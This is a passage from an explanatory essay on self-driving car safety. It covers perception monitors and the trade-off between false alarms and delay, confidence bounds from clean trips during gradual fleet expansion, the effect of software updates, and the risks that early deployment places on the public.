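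An imperfect monitor can still be useful where danger is common. In simulated emergencies, braking whenever the monitor raised an alarm cut one planner's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. In ordinary traffic, where danger is rare, the same monitor would mostly trigger unnecessary braking. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also tends to delay correct ones, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in each second of delay. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) analyses this trade-off between false alarms and delay mathematically.

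These results come from recordings much like those used to train the monitors. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) also tested a monitor for missed people on unfamiliar images, though they used general photographs rather than driving scenes. They set the monitor to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, up from 64.3% without a monitor. The figure was 71.4% for images with rain, snow or fog. It was lowest, averaging 34.2%, for six kinds of image that differed most from the monitor's training data, including cartoons and tattoos.

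The car does not have to stop every time a monitor raises an alarm. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes software that replaces an uncertain value with the worst plausible one, or chooses a wider safety margin. If the car is unsure how slippery the road is for the vehicle ahead, it can leave a longer gap, on the assumption that this vehicle will brake as hard as possible. A false alarm then makes the gap a few metres longer than it needed to be. This works less well for missed pedestrians, because the worst plausible case is a person behind every parked van, and a car that always assumed this would have to drive through the city very slowly.

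### Earning a larger fleet

Gradual release limits how many people are exposed to problems that the tests and monitors miss. Companies start with a few cars and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much confidence this practice justifies. They estimate the probability that the fleet will get through a limited further period without a mishap, because safety over such a period is easier to support than a very low failure rate per mile.

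In their model, every trip has the same unknown probability of a mishap, and trips are independent. Before release, the assessor gives a probability *P* to the car having no fault that could cause one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs no other prior belief. After *T* clean trips, the probability that the next *kT* trips will also be clean is at least the minimum, over all *x* between 0 and 1, of

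[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(1+*k*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*].

Here *x* is the chance that a faulty car would have survived the first *T* trips. With *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, the minimum is 0.94, at *x* = 0.69, because a less reliable car would probably have failed already and a more reliable one would be less likely to fail next. So 100,000 trips without failure support 94% confidence that the next 500,000 will also be failure-free. An assessor who requires 95% confidence can approve about 310,000 more trips.

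A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If the company adds cars at a constant rate, the total number of trips grows with the square of time, so the fleet makes five times as many further trips in √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times the period already elapsed. A clean first year then supports about 17 more months.

The result depends heavily on the initial belief. At *P* = 0.5 and a required confidence of 95%, a first year without mishaps, with a steadily growing fleet, supports only five more weeks of operation. The developer therefore needs a strong case before the first trip, and much of that case comes from tests that may not represent the road. Bishop and colleagues consider complete freedom from dangerous faults plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes for fixed obstacles, but not for the learned software that drives a car in traffic. For the driving software,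 they rely instead on a belief that the mishap rate is below a tiny limit. A limit of one in 100 million trips adds about 1% to the risk over a million trips, so this approach works only for fairly short periods. A single mishap also invalidates the argument, and the paper leaves open how confidence would recover.

### The first winter

The model assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Suppose a fleet starts driving in April and grows steadily. By October, the formula supports almost nine more months of service, including the winter, even though the cars have never driven in winter.

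Bishop and Povyakalo's largest-ratio rule corrects this. The developer divides planned trips by past trips for each condition and uses the largest ratio as *k*. Suppose the fleet has made 100,000 clean trips, 1,000 of them in snow, and plans 100,000 more, 20,000 of them in snow. For all trips together, *k* is 1, which at *P* = 0.9 gives 97.4% confidence. For snow, *k* is 20 and confidence drops to 91.7%, so the assessor has to accept about three times the risk of a mishap. If the fleet had made no trips in snow, the clean record would add nothing, and confidence would stay at the assessor's initial 90%, provided that this initial belief covered snow.

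A new city raises the same problem, even if its weather is familiar. Unless the developer can put an upper limit on how much harder the new streets are, the fleet there has to start small again. A company that counts its trips by city, weather and light can at least expand each part of the service in proportion to that part's record.

### What survives an update?

After approval, the UN rules of 2026 also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that countries disagreed in May over whether to finish the guidance on these rules early.

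In-service data can fill the biggest gap in the original safety case, since the fleet can log how often it drives at night, in rain or past roadworks. But event reports alone reveal little about misperceptions, because a car has no record of a pedestrian it never detected and did not hit. To measure the miss rate, the developer has to pay people to label a random sample of the logs.

The developer then retrains the network on what it finds in the logs, but the clean trips were driven by the old version. The new version may fail where the old one did not, as with Waymo's school bus update. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to learned systems may even make the failure rate fluctuate without clear improvement. Their model holds only between updates, unless the developer can show that an update did not make the car less safe.

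Regression testing, which means running the new version on old test cases to see whether anything has got worse, supplies part of that evidence. Let *r* be the share of encounters that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. Then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + *r*.

If the developer replays 30,000 independent encounters and finds no new failure, *r* is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If service had shown that the old version failed less than once in a million encounters, the upper bound on the new version's failure rate is about a hundred times higher. Regression testing therefore restores confidence only down to the failure rate that the replayed set is large enough to test. That set must also resemble current service and exclude the training recordings. To test under conditions closer to service, a developer can run the new network in the fleet's cars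 for some weeks while the old one still drives, and have people examine the cases where the two disagree.

### Who tests the monitor?

A monitor for untested conditions has to work in conditions that its own tests did not contain, so those tests have the same problem of representativeness as the perception system's. Christensen and colleagues leave learned novelty detectors out of their method for this reason, noting that such a detector "would itself require another ODD".

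Some monitors are simple enough to verify without a vast collection of street scenes. Engineers understand how a rain sensor or a map boundary works and can test either thoroughly. These monitors help with conditions that someone has identified in advance, but not with those nobody anticipated, such as a person in an unusual costume.

Another reply is that the monitor can be much less reliable than the car. In the earlier example, 0.3% of encounters were of an unseen kind. A monitor that catches 90% of these leaves 0.03% undetected, which may fit within a target of 0.1%. To support the 90% figure with 95% confidence, the developer could withhold 29 kinds of encounter from the monitor's training and show that it catches them all. This experiment is feasible, unlike one to show a failure rate of one in a million. But it assumes that truly unknown kinds are as easy to recognise as the withheld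 ones, and engineers can withhold only kinds they already know. The results on unfamiliar photographs suggest that 90% would also be hard to reach without constant false alarms.

Gradual release avoids this difficulty because the cars meet unexpected conditions on real roads, but it puts the public at risk. Suppose a new car causes ten times as many deaths per mile as the human average given in the RAND report. Over its first 5 million miles, it would cause about 0.5 expected deaths, compared with 0.05 for human drivers. There is a 58% chance that nobody dies in this stage. If the company took the absence of deaths as permission to drive 25 million more miles, the second stage would cause 2.7 expected deaths.

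Bishop and colleagues allow a mishap to mean any accident, or even any breach of a set safety margin. Counting these lesser events helps because a small fleet would reveal an excess of them much sooner. Human drivers also kill people, so delaying the car's release does harm if the car is safer than they are. At this stage nobody knows whether it is, and the pedestrians around it have not agreed to take part in finding out.

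A supervising driver in each car reduces the danger during the first stage of release but makes the record harder to interpret. When the driver takes over to avoid a pedestrian, the developer has to judge, often by simulation, whether the car would have seen the pedestrian in time.
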